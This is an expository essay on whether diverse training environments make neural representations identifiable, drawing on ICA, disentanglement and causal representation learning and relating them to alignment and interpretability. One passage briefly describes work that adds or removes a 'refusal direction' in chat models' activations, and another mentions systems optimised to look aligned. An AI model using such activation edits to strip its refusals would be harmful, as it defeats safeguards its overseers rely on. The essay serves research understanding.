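# Whether training across many environments pins down the meaning of learned representations

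## The question and the argument behind it

A neural network represents each input as a long list of numbers, its internal activations, and computes its answer from them. Engineers choose the data and the training objective, but the network learns the representation during training. Many different representations would usually fit the same data equally well, so a network that predicts correctly may still rely on categories that no person would recognise.

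One proposal for narrowing this freedom is to train on data from many different sources, in the hope that their differences rule out all but one candidate representation. This matters for alignment, the effort to make AI systems try to do what people want, because a system is easier to direct when its concepts are known. The proposal is also timely because the largest models already go through pretraining, a long first stage in which a model learns to predict a huge and varied dataset (for a language model, the next piece of text) before anyone tunes its behaviour.

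### Cows on grass, camels on sand

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019) describes a network trained to tell cows from camels in photographs. Most of the cow pictures were taken in green pastures and most of the camel pictures in deserts. The network trains successfully but then fails on easy pictures of cows on sandy beaches, because it has learned to classify green landscapes as cows and beige landscapes as camels.

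Latent variables are the unobserved quantities that generate the observed data. In this example, they include the kind of animal, its position, the ground under it and the strength of the sun. The mixing function is the unknown function that turns latent variables into data, in this case the optics that turn a scene into a grid of pixels. It is called a mixing function because every pixel depends on several latent variables at once. The network receives only the pixels, and its representation may or may not undo the mixing.

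An environment is a source or condition of data collection that has its own probability distribution but shares some mechanisms with other environments. Arjovsky and colleagues imagine two countries. In one, 80% of the cow pictures show green pasture, and in the other 90% do. Cows look the same and cameras work the same way in both countries. The rule "green means cow" therefore identifies 80% of the cows in the first country and 90% in the second, and that difference is a clue that grass is not part of what makes something a cow. If someone pools the two collections in equal parts and discards the country labels, the rule identifies 85% of the cows and the difference is no longer visible.

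A beach photograph exposes this sort of mismatch, but another sort doesn't show up in a network's answers to any photograph. Suppose one network has internal coordinates *a* for the animal and *g* for the ground, while a second network has *u* = *a* + *g* and *v* = *a* − *g* instead. The second network's final layer only has to compute (*u* + *v*)/2 to recover *a*, and the two networks then give the same answer to every picture. Arjovsky and colleagues state the general fact that applying any invertible recoding to a representation leaves the predictor unchanged if the inverse of the recoding is built into the final layer.

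A model can predict well without containing concepts that people would recognise. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, gives an extreme example in *Alignment By Default* (2020). A simulation of every molecule in a forest would predict everything predictable about the trees, but nothing in it would directly stand for "tree". Someone would still have to specify which arrangements of molecules count as a tree.

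*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) examines a case small enough to inspect, in which each network takes the coordinates of a pixel and returns its colour, and so draws a single picture. In one network that draws a skull, the symmetry of the face is visible in the internal activations and in how the picture responds to a small change in a weight. Conventional training usually produces a network that draws a normal-looking skull but represents the two sides of the face through two separate, tangled pathways.

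### The rotation problem

The simplest mathematical form of this freedom is much older than deep learning. Moran and Aragam (2026), in *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning*, introduce it through factor analysis, a classical statistical method. Let the latent variables form a vector *z* and let the mixing function be a fixed matrix *B*, so that the data are

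x = Bz.

(Their version adds some noise to each observation, which makes no difference to the argument.) Let *z* be standard Gaussian: each latent variable follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, independently of the others. Now take any rotation matrix *P* and define

z′ = Pᵀz and B′ = BP.

A rotation followed by its reverse does nothing, so PPᵀ is the identity matrix, and

B′z′ = BPPᵀz = Bz = x.

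The new latent variables and the new matrix produce exactly the same data as the originals. *z*′ also has the same distribution as the original latent variables, because rotating a standard Gaussian leaves its distribution unchanged.

With two latent variables the arithmetic is easy to follow. Let z₁ be the size of the animal and z₂ the brightness of the day, both on a standardised scale, and rotate by an eighth of a turn:

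z₁′ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and z₂′ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2.

Each new variable again has variance 1. Their covariance is half the variance of z₂ minus half the variance of z₁, which is zero. Because they are jointly Gaussian, they are therefore independent. A pixel value of 2z₁ becomes √2·z₁′ − √2·z₂′, which is the same number. So a model built on "size plus brightness" and "brightness minus size" fits every photograph exactly as well as a model built on size and brightness.

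More photographs from the same source do not help distinguish *B* from *B′*. Beyond the mean, Gaussian data of this kind can reveal only how the pixels vary together, which in the noiseless case is the matrix BBᵀ. The rotated model gives the same matrix, since B′B′ᵀ = BPPᵀBᵀ = BBᵀ. Extra photographs only make the estimate of BBᵀ more precise.

Statisticians call a model identifiable when unlimited data leave only one solution, up to some stated set of changes. The linear model is not identifiable, and neither is the general model in which a neural network replaces *B*, since it includes the linear model as a special case. Moran and Aragam stress that this doesn't matter for some purposes, such as generating realistic pictures, which a model can do whichever axes it uses. They explain the striking progress of generative AI partly by suggesting that producing samples from a distribution is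 easier than recovering the variables behind it.

There are two ways to remove this ambiguity. One is to assume more about the latent variables or the mixing. For instance, if the latent variables are independent and not Gaussian, the cloud is no longer round, and in the noiseless linear model only their order and scale remain undetermined. The result fails if two or more of them are Gaussian. Users of factor analysis in psychology long relied on something similar without a proof. They fitted the model, then rotated it by a rule of thumb such as Varimax (1958). Moran and Aragam credit a 2023 paper with showing why this works when the factors have a suitable heavy-tailed distribution.

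The other way is to find richer data from different environments. This is where the optimistic argument starts.

### The optimistic argument

It has four premises:

1. Broad pretraining supplies many differing environments.
2. Enough differing environments leave only one representation, up to harmless changes.
3. The concepts in that representation correspond to human concepts.
4. A model whose concepts match human ones is easier to align.

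Pretraining data are clearly varied, with court rulings, recipes, physics lectures and arguments between strangers from many countries and decades. It is less clear that these count as environments in the relevant sense, because they are usually shuffled together. Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate the problem with handwritten digits. The NIST collection came from different writers under different conditions. MNIST, the popular dataset derived from it, carefully mixes the writers, which discards the information about what is stable from one writer to the next. A model may be able to guess the source of a text from the text itself, which would restore some of what shuffling removes, but how much is an open question.

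Theorems support the premise about uniqueness. *Unsupervised learning of physical concepts via causal representation learning* (2026) builds on a proof that sufficiently diverse environments determine the underlying concepts up to relabelling, rescaling and shifting. These changes are harmless because a network that stores size in a different coordinate, or measures it in other units or from another zero, still has size as one of its variables. A rotation does more damage, since it replaces size and brightness with two blends of them. The result depends heavily on the environments being sufficiently diverse. To recover two concepts, one of the paper's experiments used a base distribution and three altered environments, and each alteration had to be of the right kind. *Beyond identifiability* (2026) studies how few environments can be enough, and aims for a number that grows only with the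 logarithm of the number of latent variables.

Even if training led every network to the same variable, that variable could still be a blend that no human uses. Representations can agree from one training run to the next without agreeing with the real variables behind the data, so *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) treats these as separate properties. Even the real variables need not be the ones that people have words for.

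*Natural Abstractions*, a 2023 survey by Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner, illustrates the worry with a rotating gear. One system might track the gear's speed and its temperature. Another might track only a weighted sum of the two, and since the weights can vary smoothly, there is a continuous family of such systems, each with a slightly different concept. This is the rotation problem again, and the correspondence premise needs some reason why learners avoid the blends that people avoid. That reason may hold for some concepts and fail for others. One commenter on Wentworth's 2021 post *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* finds the hypothesis more plausible for "tree" than for "justice", because the human idea of justice probably depends on social instincts with a long and accidental evolutionary history.

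The last premise rests on Wentworth's observation, in the post, that people care about trees, cars and other people, and not directly about the quantum state of the world. Human values are thus a function of humans' own latent variables. If a model has different latent variables, even a perfect statement of what someone wants has to be translated into them, and nobody knows how to write that translation. Wentworth thinks that sharing the same variables would "dramatically simplify" alignment. Some experimental work points in the same direction. *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (2024) reports that an AI agent with human-like representations is better placed to learn a person's values safely.

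"Easier" can still mean unlikely to succeed, though. Wentworth's *Alignment By Default* gives about a 70% chance that a model trained only to predict ends up with a simple internal stand-in for human values. If it does, Wentworth gives a 10 to 20% chance that further training on rough data about what people want leads the model to use that stand-in, because doing so is the easiest way to score well. Wentworth gave the whole path about a 10% chance of working in the short term and perhaps half that in the long term. These are one person's guesses from 2020, but they show that someone can think a model is quite likely to learn a stand-in for human values and still expect most of the difficulty to lie elsewhere, in this case in systems that end up optimised to look as if they are doing what people want.

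### Who finds it attractive, and why interpretability is involved

The argument draws on three groups. Proponents of natural abstractions think that the world itself favours certain summaries and that most minds will find them. They make much of the case that concepts are shared and that this is useful for alignment. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions* estimates their effort at the equivalent of one to ten full-time researchers. Proponents of representational convergence come from mainstream machine learning. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that different networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Researchers in causal representation learning, who try to build models whose internal variables are the causes behind the data, supply the uniqueness theorems. Many of them work on genes and cell images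 and have no particular stake in alignment.

The question interests people partly because different agents seem to form similar concepts in practice. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, mention that babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, which could hardly happen unless they had already narrowed down what the word might mean. They also mention that researchers can graft parts of one neural network onto another. But they raise a problem, which they trace to the philosopher W. V. Quine, that two agents can agree on every prediction and still have completely different internal structures. They see convergence as more or less the default, but think a guarantee of it is missing.

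Such a guarantee matters most immediately for interpretability, the attempt to understand a network by examining its insides. If training leaves the representation free to rotate, as in the rotation example, a researcher can still train a probe, a simple classifier that reads a concept from the representation. A linear probe will find size in the rotated network as easily as in the original. But the researcher can't conclude that size is one of the variables the network uses, because "size plus brightness" is an equally good candidate. A list of what each coordinate means also could not be relied on for another network, which may use different axes. Moran and Aragam argue that this freedom also makes it hard to certify a generative model's behaviour with tools applied after training. They prefer to build models with identifiable variables from the start.

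One participant in the same comment thread distinguishes a "useful abstraction hypothesis", that there are good compact summaries of the world, from a "unique abstraction hypothesis", that there is only one good set of them. The participant argues that only the unique version makes alignment much easier, because only then would people and their AI systems be using the same concepts. The participant believes only the useful version but is still fairly hopeful, because a system could collect a great many useful abstractions and the human ones might well be among them. The remaining task would be to find a way to identify the human ones.

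## Agreement between training runs and agreement with the world

Anyone who claims that training leaves only one possible set of concepts has to define when two sets count as the same. A neural network's parameters are not strictly identifiable, because swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, changes the parameters but not what the network computes. Researchers therefore usually ask whether the representation is identifiable, rather than the weights, and they treat some changes to it as harmless.

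Walter Nelson and colleagues, in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, make this exact. Suppose two people train the same model on unlimited data until the expected loss, the average training error, is as low as it can go. They end up with representation functions f and f′. The representation is statistically identifiable if every such pair satisfies

‖f − h∘f′‖ ≤ ε

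for some allowed change h. Here h∘f′ means applying f′ and then h, the bars give the largest gap over all inputs (ignoring inputs of probability zero), and ε is a tolerance, which is 0 in the exact case. Structural identifiability also needs a true latent vector u behind each input. Every optimal f must then satisfy

‖h∘f − u‖ ≤ ε

for some allowed h. The allowed changes are the residual ambiguity, meaning whatever the data leave open. (Moran and Aragam use "statistical identifiability" differently, for recovering the latent variables as opposed to the causal graph that connects them.)

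Agreement with the world implies agreement between runs. If h turns f into u and h′ turns f′ into u, then applying h′ and then the inverse of h turns f′ into f. With a tolerance above zero, the inverse of h might magnify small errors, so Nelson and colleagues also need a limit on how much the allowed changes can magnify them.

Agreement between training runs does not imply agreement with the world. Suppose the truth is y = x² plus noise, with x spread evenly between 0 and 1. Everyone who fits a straight line to unlimited data by least squares gets y = x − 1/6. These fits agree perfectly but are wrong at almost every input, by as much as 1/6 at the two ends. They do recover something real, the straight line nearest to the curve, but the analyst wanted the curve itself.

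A representation can fail in the same way. Suppose size and brightness each have variance 1, as in the rotation example, but have a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because larger animals live in sunnier places. Suppose also that the mixing function is a plain rotation. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, will return "size plus brightness" (variance 1.5) and "size minus brightness" (variance 0.5) on every run, apart from their signs. Whether this result is wrong depends on which changes count as harmless. If any linear recoding is harmless, the method has found size and brightness. If only reordering and sign changes are harmless, it has found the same two blends of size and brightness on every run.

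### What each kind of ambiguity leaves of a concept

Suppose a language model stores the concept "this statement is true" as a number *t*, positive for true statements and negative for false ones, and stores the formality of the wording as a separate number *s*. The table shows what a researcher can count on finding again in another training run, depending on how much ambiguity remains.

| Allowed change | Can a linear probe read truth? | Do distances survive? | Does one coordinate stand for truth? |
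|---|---|---|---|
| Any invertible map | Not guaranteed | No | No |
| Invertible linear map | Yes | No | No |
| Rotation | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reordering and sign change | Yes | Yes | Yes, at an unknown position and with an unknown sign |
| Mixing with causal ancestors | Yes, if the mixing is linear | No | Only if truth has no causes among the latent variables |

An arbitrary invertible map can preserve little of a representation's geometry. For example, if *t* and *s* are the coordinates of a point on a plane, one such map rotates each point about the origin by an angle proportional to its distance from the origin. The map loses no information, since anyone who knows the rule can rotate the points back. But it winds the half of the plane that held the true statements into a spiral, so no straight line separates them from the false ones.

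A linear map between two runs' representations preserves a probe's ability to read a concept, but it doesn't always preserve the angles between directions. Suppose one run stores truth and formality as (*t*, *s*) and a second stores them as (*t*, *s* + *t*). A probe with weights (1, 0) reads truth from both. Steering means adding a vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour. To raise truth by one unit without changing formality, a researcher would add (1, 0) in the first run and (1, 1) in the second. The steering vector therefore points the same way as the probe in the first run but is 45 degrees away from it in the second. A researcher who saw only the first run might easily conclude that reading a concept and changing it use the same direction.

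This can't happen when the runs differ only by a rotation, because probes and steering vectors rotate together. Rotations also preserve distances, so we can ask which statements are neighbours, or how large a push would move a statement's representation from false to true. If the runs can also differ in overall scale, angles and nearest neighbours stay the same, but the size of the push can change.

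Once runs can differ only in the order and signs of their coordinates, truth has its own coordinate in each run, perhaps the seventh in one and the two-hundredth, with its sign flipped, in another. Nelson and colleagues regard this remaining ambiguity as generally impossible to resolve, since nothing determines whether an object's horizontal position should increase from left to right or from right to left. The sign matters more for truth, because someone who has it backwards will read every falsehood as true, but a few labelled statements would be enough to determine it. Much of the literature calls a representation disentangled when roughly this much ambiguity remains. The definition in Moran and Aragam is slightly looser and also allows a separate invertible function to transform each variable.

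A separate problem arises when latent variables cause one another, because the learned coordinate for a variable may also depend on that variable's causal ancestors. Suppose the kind of publication affects whether a statement is true, because encyclopedias print fewer falsehoods than tabloids. The coordinate for truth may then also depend on publication type, so that the same false sentence scores higher in an encyclopedia than in a tabloid. The coordinate for publication type avoids this mixing if nothing else in the model causes publication type. The ambiguity can remain after soft interventions, which change how a variable depends on its causes without removing that dependence.

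In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) apply these distinctions to interpretability research. The linear representation hypothesis is roughly that networks store concepts as directions. They argue that it is a family of claims, and that each is incomplete until its author specifies the changes of representation under which it should hold. A claim that holds under a larger set of changes is stronger.

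Yao and colleagues use the work of Arditi and colleagues (2024) on how chat models refuse requests as one of their cases. Arditi and colleagues estimated one vector and added it to the activations, where its length matters. They also removed the activations' component along the vector, where only its direction matters. Both interventions worked. But Yao and colleagues think the conclusion that a single direction controls refusal is stronger than either experiment supports, because it combines evidence that holds under different sets of changes.

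Sometimes the architecture leaves part of a representation arbitrary. A language model's attention layers compare "query" and "key" vectors by taking their dot product. Multiplying all the queries by an invertible matrix and all the keys by its inverse transpose leaves every dot product unchanged, at least in ordinary dot-product attention, but the angles between keys can change. Those angles therefore describe one setting of the weights, and another setting that computes the same function can give different angles.

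They consider the obvious objection that training produces one particular set of weights, and its geometry is a fact about the model people actually have. They agree, but reply that the geometry has to recur across training runs before anyone attributes it to more than that one run. The objection seems fair for a team that only wants to monitor one deployed model, but it doesn't help someone who hopes to carry a list of concepts from one model to the next.

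### Why one environment is not enough

In the linear model, independent and non-Gaussian latent variables were enough to remove the rotation. Methods that rely on this are called independent component analysis (ICA), because they look for independent variables behind mixed signals. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) describes the same remedy for a related problem. Linear Gaussian regression leaves open which variable affects which, and non-Gaussianity can settle the direction. Independence is not enough, however, when the mixing function is nonlinear, as it surely is in a photograph.

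Moran and Aragam set out the conditions that a false solution must satisfy. If z are the true latent variables, f is the true mixing function and m is an invertible recoding, then m(z) is a rival solution when the model permits both the distribution of m(z) and the mixing function f∘m⁻¹. When the model permits every invertible mixing function, the second condition excludes no recodings, so only the assumption of independence can exclude the bad ones.

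Independence alone does not identify the true latent variables if the mixing function is unrestricted. Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999), in *Nonlinear independent component analysis*, proved that there are then always infinitely many solutions, and they showed how to construct them. Suppose a farmer records the height and weight of many cows, and the true latent variables are age and diet. Define y₁ as a cow's height percentile in the whole herd, and y₂ as its weight percentile among cows of exactly that height. At every height, y₂ is spread evenly from 0 to 1, so it is independent of y₁. Height can be recovered from y₁, and weight from height and y₂. A mixing function can therefore generate the herd's data from two independent variables, neither of which is age or diet.

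With more measurements the recipe continues in the same way. Given independent variables y₁, …, yₘ and a further measurement x, the next variable is

yₘ₊₁ = P(X ≤ x | y₁, …, yₘ),

the percentile of x among cases that share all the earlier values. *The Incomplete Rosetta Stone Problem* (2019) reviews the construction and shows how easily the solutions multiply. One can apply a linear map to the measurements before starting, or rearrange the finished cube of percentiles in any way that preserves volume. Starting with weight instead of height also gives a different pair. Non-Gaussianity is no help here, because anyone can convert a percentile into a variable with whatever distribution they like.

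The recipe never uses the assumption that the true variables are independent, and *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) notes that it produces independent variables even when the true ones are not independent. Finding independent variables behind a dataset is therefore no evidence that they are the true ones. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) describes the model as "seriously unidentifiable" when the observations are independent samples from one distribution, with no order in time or similar structure. A learner with a single environment and shuffled data is in this situation.

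Knowing the exact distribution of the true variables isn't enough to identify them either. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved that for any two or more independent latent variables with a density, there are infinitely many invertible recodings with the same joint distribution as the originals, in which almost every change to one original variable alters all of the new ones.

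Their proof uses the rotation again. It converts each variable to its percentile, converts the percentiles to standard Gaussians, rotates so that every new variable depends on every old one, and then reverses the two conversions. For example, an animal at the 50th percentile for size on a day at the 84th percentile for brightness has Gaussian values (0, 1). A 45-degree rotation gives (0.71, 0.71), and converting back puts both new variables at about the 76th percentile. If only the animal's size changes, rising to the 84th percentile, the Gaussian values become (1, 1) and the rotation gives (1.41, 0), so both new variables change, one to the 92nd percentile and the other to the 50th.

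A learner that sees only pictures cannot tell these two accounts apart, because they generate the same pictures with the same frequencies. A representation that is disentangled under one account is entangled under the other. Locatello and colleagues note that the theorem covers arbitrary generating processes, and that real ones may have structure a learner can exploit through its inductive biases, which are built-in preferences for some solutions over others. They say that the model needs biases to select particular solutions, and that the data must suit those biases for the selected solutions to match the real process. This is close to the distinction between the two kinds of identifiability. A strong enough preference can make training runs agree with one another whatever the world is like, but they will agree with the world only if the preference fits it.

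They also tested how well the existing biases worked. They trained more than 12,000 models on seven sets of simple images with known latent variables. They used six methods designed to encourage disentanglement, each at six strengths, with 50 random seeds for each combination. (A seed fixes the random choices in training, such as the starting weights.) The choice of method explained on average 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores. Method and strength together explained 59%, and the rest was due to the seed. They could not find a reliable way to pick out the good runs without labels. Settings that did well on one dataset and measure matched or beat a random choice 80.7% of the time on the same dataset and measure with a new seed, but only 54.9% of the time when both the dataset and the measure changed.

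The effect of the seed on the scores is evidence that runs disagreed with each other as well as with the truth, because two runs that differed only by reordering and sign changes should have received about the same score. Some of the spread may come from imperfect training, and these were small models on toy images, so the percentages probably don't transfer to large models. Still, these methods were designed to find the true variables, and the seed often mattered more than the choice of method.

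Data from one environment can be enough to identify the latent variables if the mixing function or the latent distribution is restricted. Kivva and colleagues (2022), whose result Moran and Aragam review, recover the latent variables up to a linear map and a shift when the mixing function is invertible and piecewise affine and the latent variables follow a mixture of Gaussians. Other results assume that each latent variable has some observed features that depend on it alone. These assumptions may well hold for some data, but data from one environment can't establish them, because an unrestricted model with different latent variables would fit equally well.

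The alternative is to observe the same latent variables under more than one condition. *The Incomplete Rosetta Stone Problem* does this with two views of the same scene. Its theorems require the views to be sufficiently different, because a second view identical to the first would add no information.

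## How differences between environments reveal latent variables

Two environments can be enough to remove the rotation problem. Suppose an analyst records two pixel values from each photograph, x₁ = z₁ + z₂ and x₂ = z₂, where z₁ is the size of the animal and z₂ is the brightness of the day. If we write matrices row by row, the mixing is

x = Bz, with B = [[1, 1], [0, 1]].

The columns of B are (1, 0), the effect of size on the two pixels, and (1, 1), the effect of brightness. The analyst wants to find these columns without observing size or brightness.

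The photographs come from two countries, and size and brightness are independent in each. In the first country both have variance 1. In the second, the animals differ more in size, so the variances are 4 and 1. The covariance matrix of the pixels is BDBᵀ, where D has the latent variances on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. This gives

Σ₁ = [[2, 1], [1, 1]] and Σ₂ = [[5, 1], [1, 1]].

The analyst can estimate both matrices from the photographs. Multiplying the second by the inverse of the first gives

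Σ₂Σ₁⁻¹ = [[4, −3], [0, 1]].

The eigenvectors of a matrix are the directions it stretches without turning. This matrix stretches (1, 0) by a factor of 4 and leaves (1, 1) unchanged, so its eigenvectors are the columns of B.

The calculation works because part of the unknown mixing cancels:

Σ₂Σ₁⁻¹ = (BD₂Bᵀ)(BD₁Bᵀ)⁻¹ = B(D₂D₁⁻¹)B⁻¹.

The middle matrix is diagonal, and its diagonal entries are the ratios of the latent variances, 4 and 1. Eigenvectors have no fixed order or length, so the order, scale and sign of the columns remain unknown, but this ambiguity is harmless.

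The second country also rules out the rotated solution directly. After the eighth-turn rotation, the blends "size plus brightness" and "brightness minus size" remain independent in the first country, but in the second they have a covariance of (1 − 4)/2 = −1.5.

If the variances in the second country were (4, 4), Σ₂Σ₁⁻¹ would be 4I, four times the identity matrix. Every direction would be an eigenvector, and the analyst would learn nothing about B. Adding countries with variances (9, 9) and (16, 16) wouldn't help, because both variances would still change by the same factor. In this linear, noiseless setting, two environments are enough for any number of latent variables if all the variance ratios are different. If two variables share a ratio, the analyst can't separate them from each other.

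With limited data, a small difference between environments can be nearly as useless as no difference. A variance estimated from 1,000 photographs is typically off by 4 or 5%, so an analyst would struggle to tell a variance ratio of 1.1 from a ratio of 1.

Signal processing researchers used changing variances in this way long before anyone applied the idea to deep networks. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning* (Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner, 2018) cites a 1995 paper by Matsuoka and colleagues for the linear case.

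### When the mixing is nonlinear

A nonlinear mixing function has no single matrix B to find, but an unknown term still cancels. Let p_e be a probability density in environment e. If the latent variables are independent within each environment, and the mixing function f is smooth and invertible, then

log p_e(x) = Σᵢ log p_e(zᵢ) − log |det J(z)|.

Here J is the matrix of derivatives of f, and the last term measures how much f stretches or squeezes space near z. The analyst doesn't know this term. But f is the same in every environment, so subtracting the log-density in a base environment removes it:

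log p_e(x) − log p₀(x) = Σᵢ [log p_e(zᵢ) − log p₀(zᵢ)].

The left side depends only on the distributions of observable data, and the right side is a sum of terms that each involve one latent variable. If size and brightness are Gaussian with mean 0, the difference between the two countries is (3/8)z₁² − log 2, so the analyst could calculate the animal's squared size from any photograph, however complicated the optics. A third country with variances (1, 4) would reveal squared brightness in the same way. A country with variances (4, 4) would reveal only z₁² + z₂², which stays the same under any rotation.

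A classifier can estimate how the data's log-density differs between environments. In *Unsupervised Feature Extraction by Time-Contrastive Learning and Nonlinear ICA*, Hyvärinen and Morioka (2016) cut a time series into segments, which serve as environments, and train a network to classify each data point by segment. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the classifier's outputs match the log-density differences between segments. Its last hidden layer then contains, up to a linear map, the functions of the latent variables that make up those differences. If the latent variables are Gaussian with changing variances, those functions are their squares, which linear ICA can separate because they are independent and not Gaussian.

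Hyvärinen and Morioka's theorem requires the variances to change in sufficiently independent ways, which takes at least n + 1 segments for n latent variables. In principle, the analyst can also recover the signs of the latent variables, because f is invertible and the points where zᵢ = 0 therefore divide the data space into two halves that can each be given their own sign. Hyvärinen and Morioka warn that this may be very difficult in practice. In their simulations with 20 latent variables, the classifier beat chance, but training became harder as they added layers to the mixing network.

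Hyvärinen and colleagues replace the time segment with any suitable extra observation, such as a class label, the previous moment in a time series, or the sound that accompanies an image. The latent variables must be independent of one another once this observation is known. The network learns to distinguish real pairs of data and extra observation from pairs in which the extra observations have been shuffled.

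Their theorem includes a precise version of sufficient variability. Let qᵢ(zᵢ, u) be the log-density of zᵢ in environment u, and let qᵢ′ and qᵢ″ be its slope and curvature with respect to zᵢ. Collect the n slopes and n curvatures into a list of 2n numbers:

w(z, u) = (q₁′, …, qₙ′, q₁″, …, qₙ″).

For n latent variables, at every point z there must be 2n + 1 environments u₀, …, u₂ₙ for which the 2n differences w(z, uⱼ) − w(z, u₀) are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. Two latent variables therefore require at least five environments, and 1,000 require at least 2,001. An environment does not count towards the 2n + 1 if its difference is a weighted sum of the differences already counted.

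The proof shows where the 2n comes from. Suppose a learner finds other coordinates y that are also independent in every environment and fit the data perfectly, and write each true variable as zᵢ = vᵢ(y). In terms of y, the log-density difference is a sum of terms that each involve one coordinate. Differentiating it with respect to two different coordinates, yⱼ and yₖ, must therefore give zero. Doing the same to the expression in the true variables gives, for each environment u,

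Σᵢ [Δqᵢ″ · (∂vᵢ/∂yⱼ)(∂vᵢ/∂yₖ) + Δqᵢ′ · ∂²vᵢ/∂yⱼ∂yₖ] = 0,

where Δ means the value in u minus the value in u₀. For each pair of coordinates there are 2n unknowns, namely n products of first derivatives and n mixed second derivatives. The variability condition supplies 2n independent equations, and their only solution is that every unknown is zero. If all the products are zero, no true variable depends on more than one learned coordinate. The only remaining freedom is to reorder the variables and apply a separate invertible function to each.

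Gaussian variables show how the condition can fail. The log density of each variable has slope −(z − μ)/σ² and curvature −1/σ². If environments differ only in their means, the curvatures never change, so at most n of the 2n numbers can vary. If they differ only in their variances and the means are 0, each slope is z times the curvature, so again only n numbers vary freely. Changes in variance are still enough to identify the variables through their squares, as in time-contrastive learning, but changes in mean alone are not.

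Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019) prove this negative result in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*. If independent Gaussian variables have equal variance, rotating them changes their means but leaves them Gaussian, independent and equal in variance in every environment. Data from a thousand countries that differed only in average animal size and average brightness would therefore not determine the rotation.

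Khemakhem and colleagues also turn the positive theory into a working model. They adapt the variational autoencoder, a network that encodes data as latent variables and then decodes them. The standard version has the single-environment problem because it assumes one latent distribution for all the data. Their version lets the distribution depend on the environment. If there are n latent variables and k features of each one's distribution can change, the model needs nk + 1 environments, which is 2n + 1 when both the mean and the variance of a Gaussian change.

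In a simulation with five latent variables and 40 environments, the recovered variables had an average correlation above 95% with the true ones. A standard variational autoencoder and two variants designed for disentanglement failed to recover them. The theorem would require only 11 environments with changing means and variances, and the data came from the kind of process it assumes. The result is good evidence that the method can recover the latent variables when the theorem's conditions hold.

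In another of their simulations, the average of one observed measurement changed so much between environments that this measurement alone was enough to identify the environment. Time-contrastive learning then classified accurately without separating the latent variables. The theory requires the network to learn the exact log-density differences, and high accuracy does not guarantee that it has.

Xi and Bloem-Reddy describe the remaining freedom more generally in *Multiple Environments Can Reduce Indeterminacy in VAEs*. If the analyst fixes the latent distributions in advance, the only possible changes to the latent variables are those that preserve their distribution in every environment at once. With enough suitably different distributions, no change is possible. This applies even to Gaussians that differ only in their means, provided the analyst fixes those means.

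But the means the analyst fixes may be wrong. If they are a rotated version of the real means, the model can still fit the data perfectly, and every training run will find the same rotated variables. Agreement between runs therefore doesn't show that the learned variables are the real ones.

### Recovering only the concepts someone chooses

A photograph may have thousands of latent variables, most of which nobody cares about. Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Interpretable Concepts*, therefore try to recover only a chosen few. They also doubt that people would always recognise the true generating variables, and point out that people keep inventing concepts, such as "mobile phone", which was not a concept a hundred years ago.

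They treat a simple concept as a direction *a* in the latent space, so the strength of the concept in an input is the dot product ⟨a, z⟩. To create an environment, someone filters a base collection for inputs in which the concept has roughly the strength b, as when a person picks out pictures of dark red objects. If the person's judgement has Gaussian error with variance σ², the filtered distribution is

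p_C(z) ∝ p(z) · exp(−(⟨a, z⟩ − b)² / 2σ²).

Subtracting the log-densities now cancels both the base distribution p(z) and the mixing term, leaving a quadratic function of the concept's strength. The latent variables can therefore depend on one another in any way, which the theorems about independent variables do not allow.

Rajendran and colleagues' method needs n + 2 environments to recover n concepts: the base collection and n + 1 filtered ones. Adapting the proof of Khemakhem and colleagues would require 2n + 1. Seven environments can be enough to recover five concepts from a space of 1,000 latent variables, whereas Rajendran and colleagues estimate that causal representation learning would need about 1,000 environments. Their method recovers each concept's strength up to a scale and a shift, and it leaves the rest of the latent space undetermined.

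The filtered collections must still differ in the right ways. For every pair of concepts, some collection must filter on one and not the other, in each direction. The chosen strengths matter too. Take two concepts, size and brightness, with σ = 1. One collection filters for size b₁, another for brightness b₂, and a third for size c₁ and brightness c₂ together. Adding the log-density differences of the two single-concept collections and subtracting that of the joint collection cancels the squares and leaves

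(b₁ − c₁)z₁ + (b₂ − c₂)z₂ + constant.

If the joint collection uses the same size and brightness as the others, this expression is constant, so it provides no information. The theorem requires both coefficients to be nonzero. The learner can infer from the data which concepts each collection filters on.

In small simulations with two to four concepts and up to eight latent variables, the recovered strengths correlated with the true ones at 0.86 to 0.98. The method requires someone to sort the data by the concepts of interest first. This helps explain why it can recover human concepts, but it also makes the results weaker evidence that varied data would lead a model to those concepts without that sorting.

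Rajendran and colleagues then tried to make the language model LLaMA, in its 7-billion-parameter version, more truthful. An existing technique takes pairs of true and false answers to the same questions, subtracts the model's activations for the false answer from those for the true one, and averages the results. Adding this average to the model's activations should make it more truthful, because differences unrelated to truth tend to cancel if the pairs are varied enough. Their version gives more weight to pairs that resemble the current question.

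The unmodified model scored 25.7% on multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. The existing simple average raised the score to 28.8%, and the weighted average raised it to 29.5%. The weighted average also increased the model's prediction loss more, from 2.16 to 2.61, compared with 2.41 for the simple average.

The gain over the existing method is small, and the experiment doesn't test the theorem. Rajendran and colleagues assume that LLaMA already represents truth as a direction, and that its training data were diverse enough to satisfy their core assumptions. They didn't train a language model on n + 2 filtered collections and check what it learned. The experiment shows that a truth direction can be somewhat useful, but that could be true even if another training run stored truth differently.

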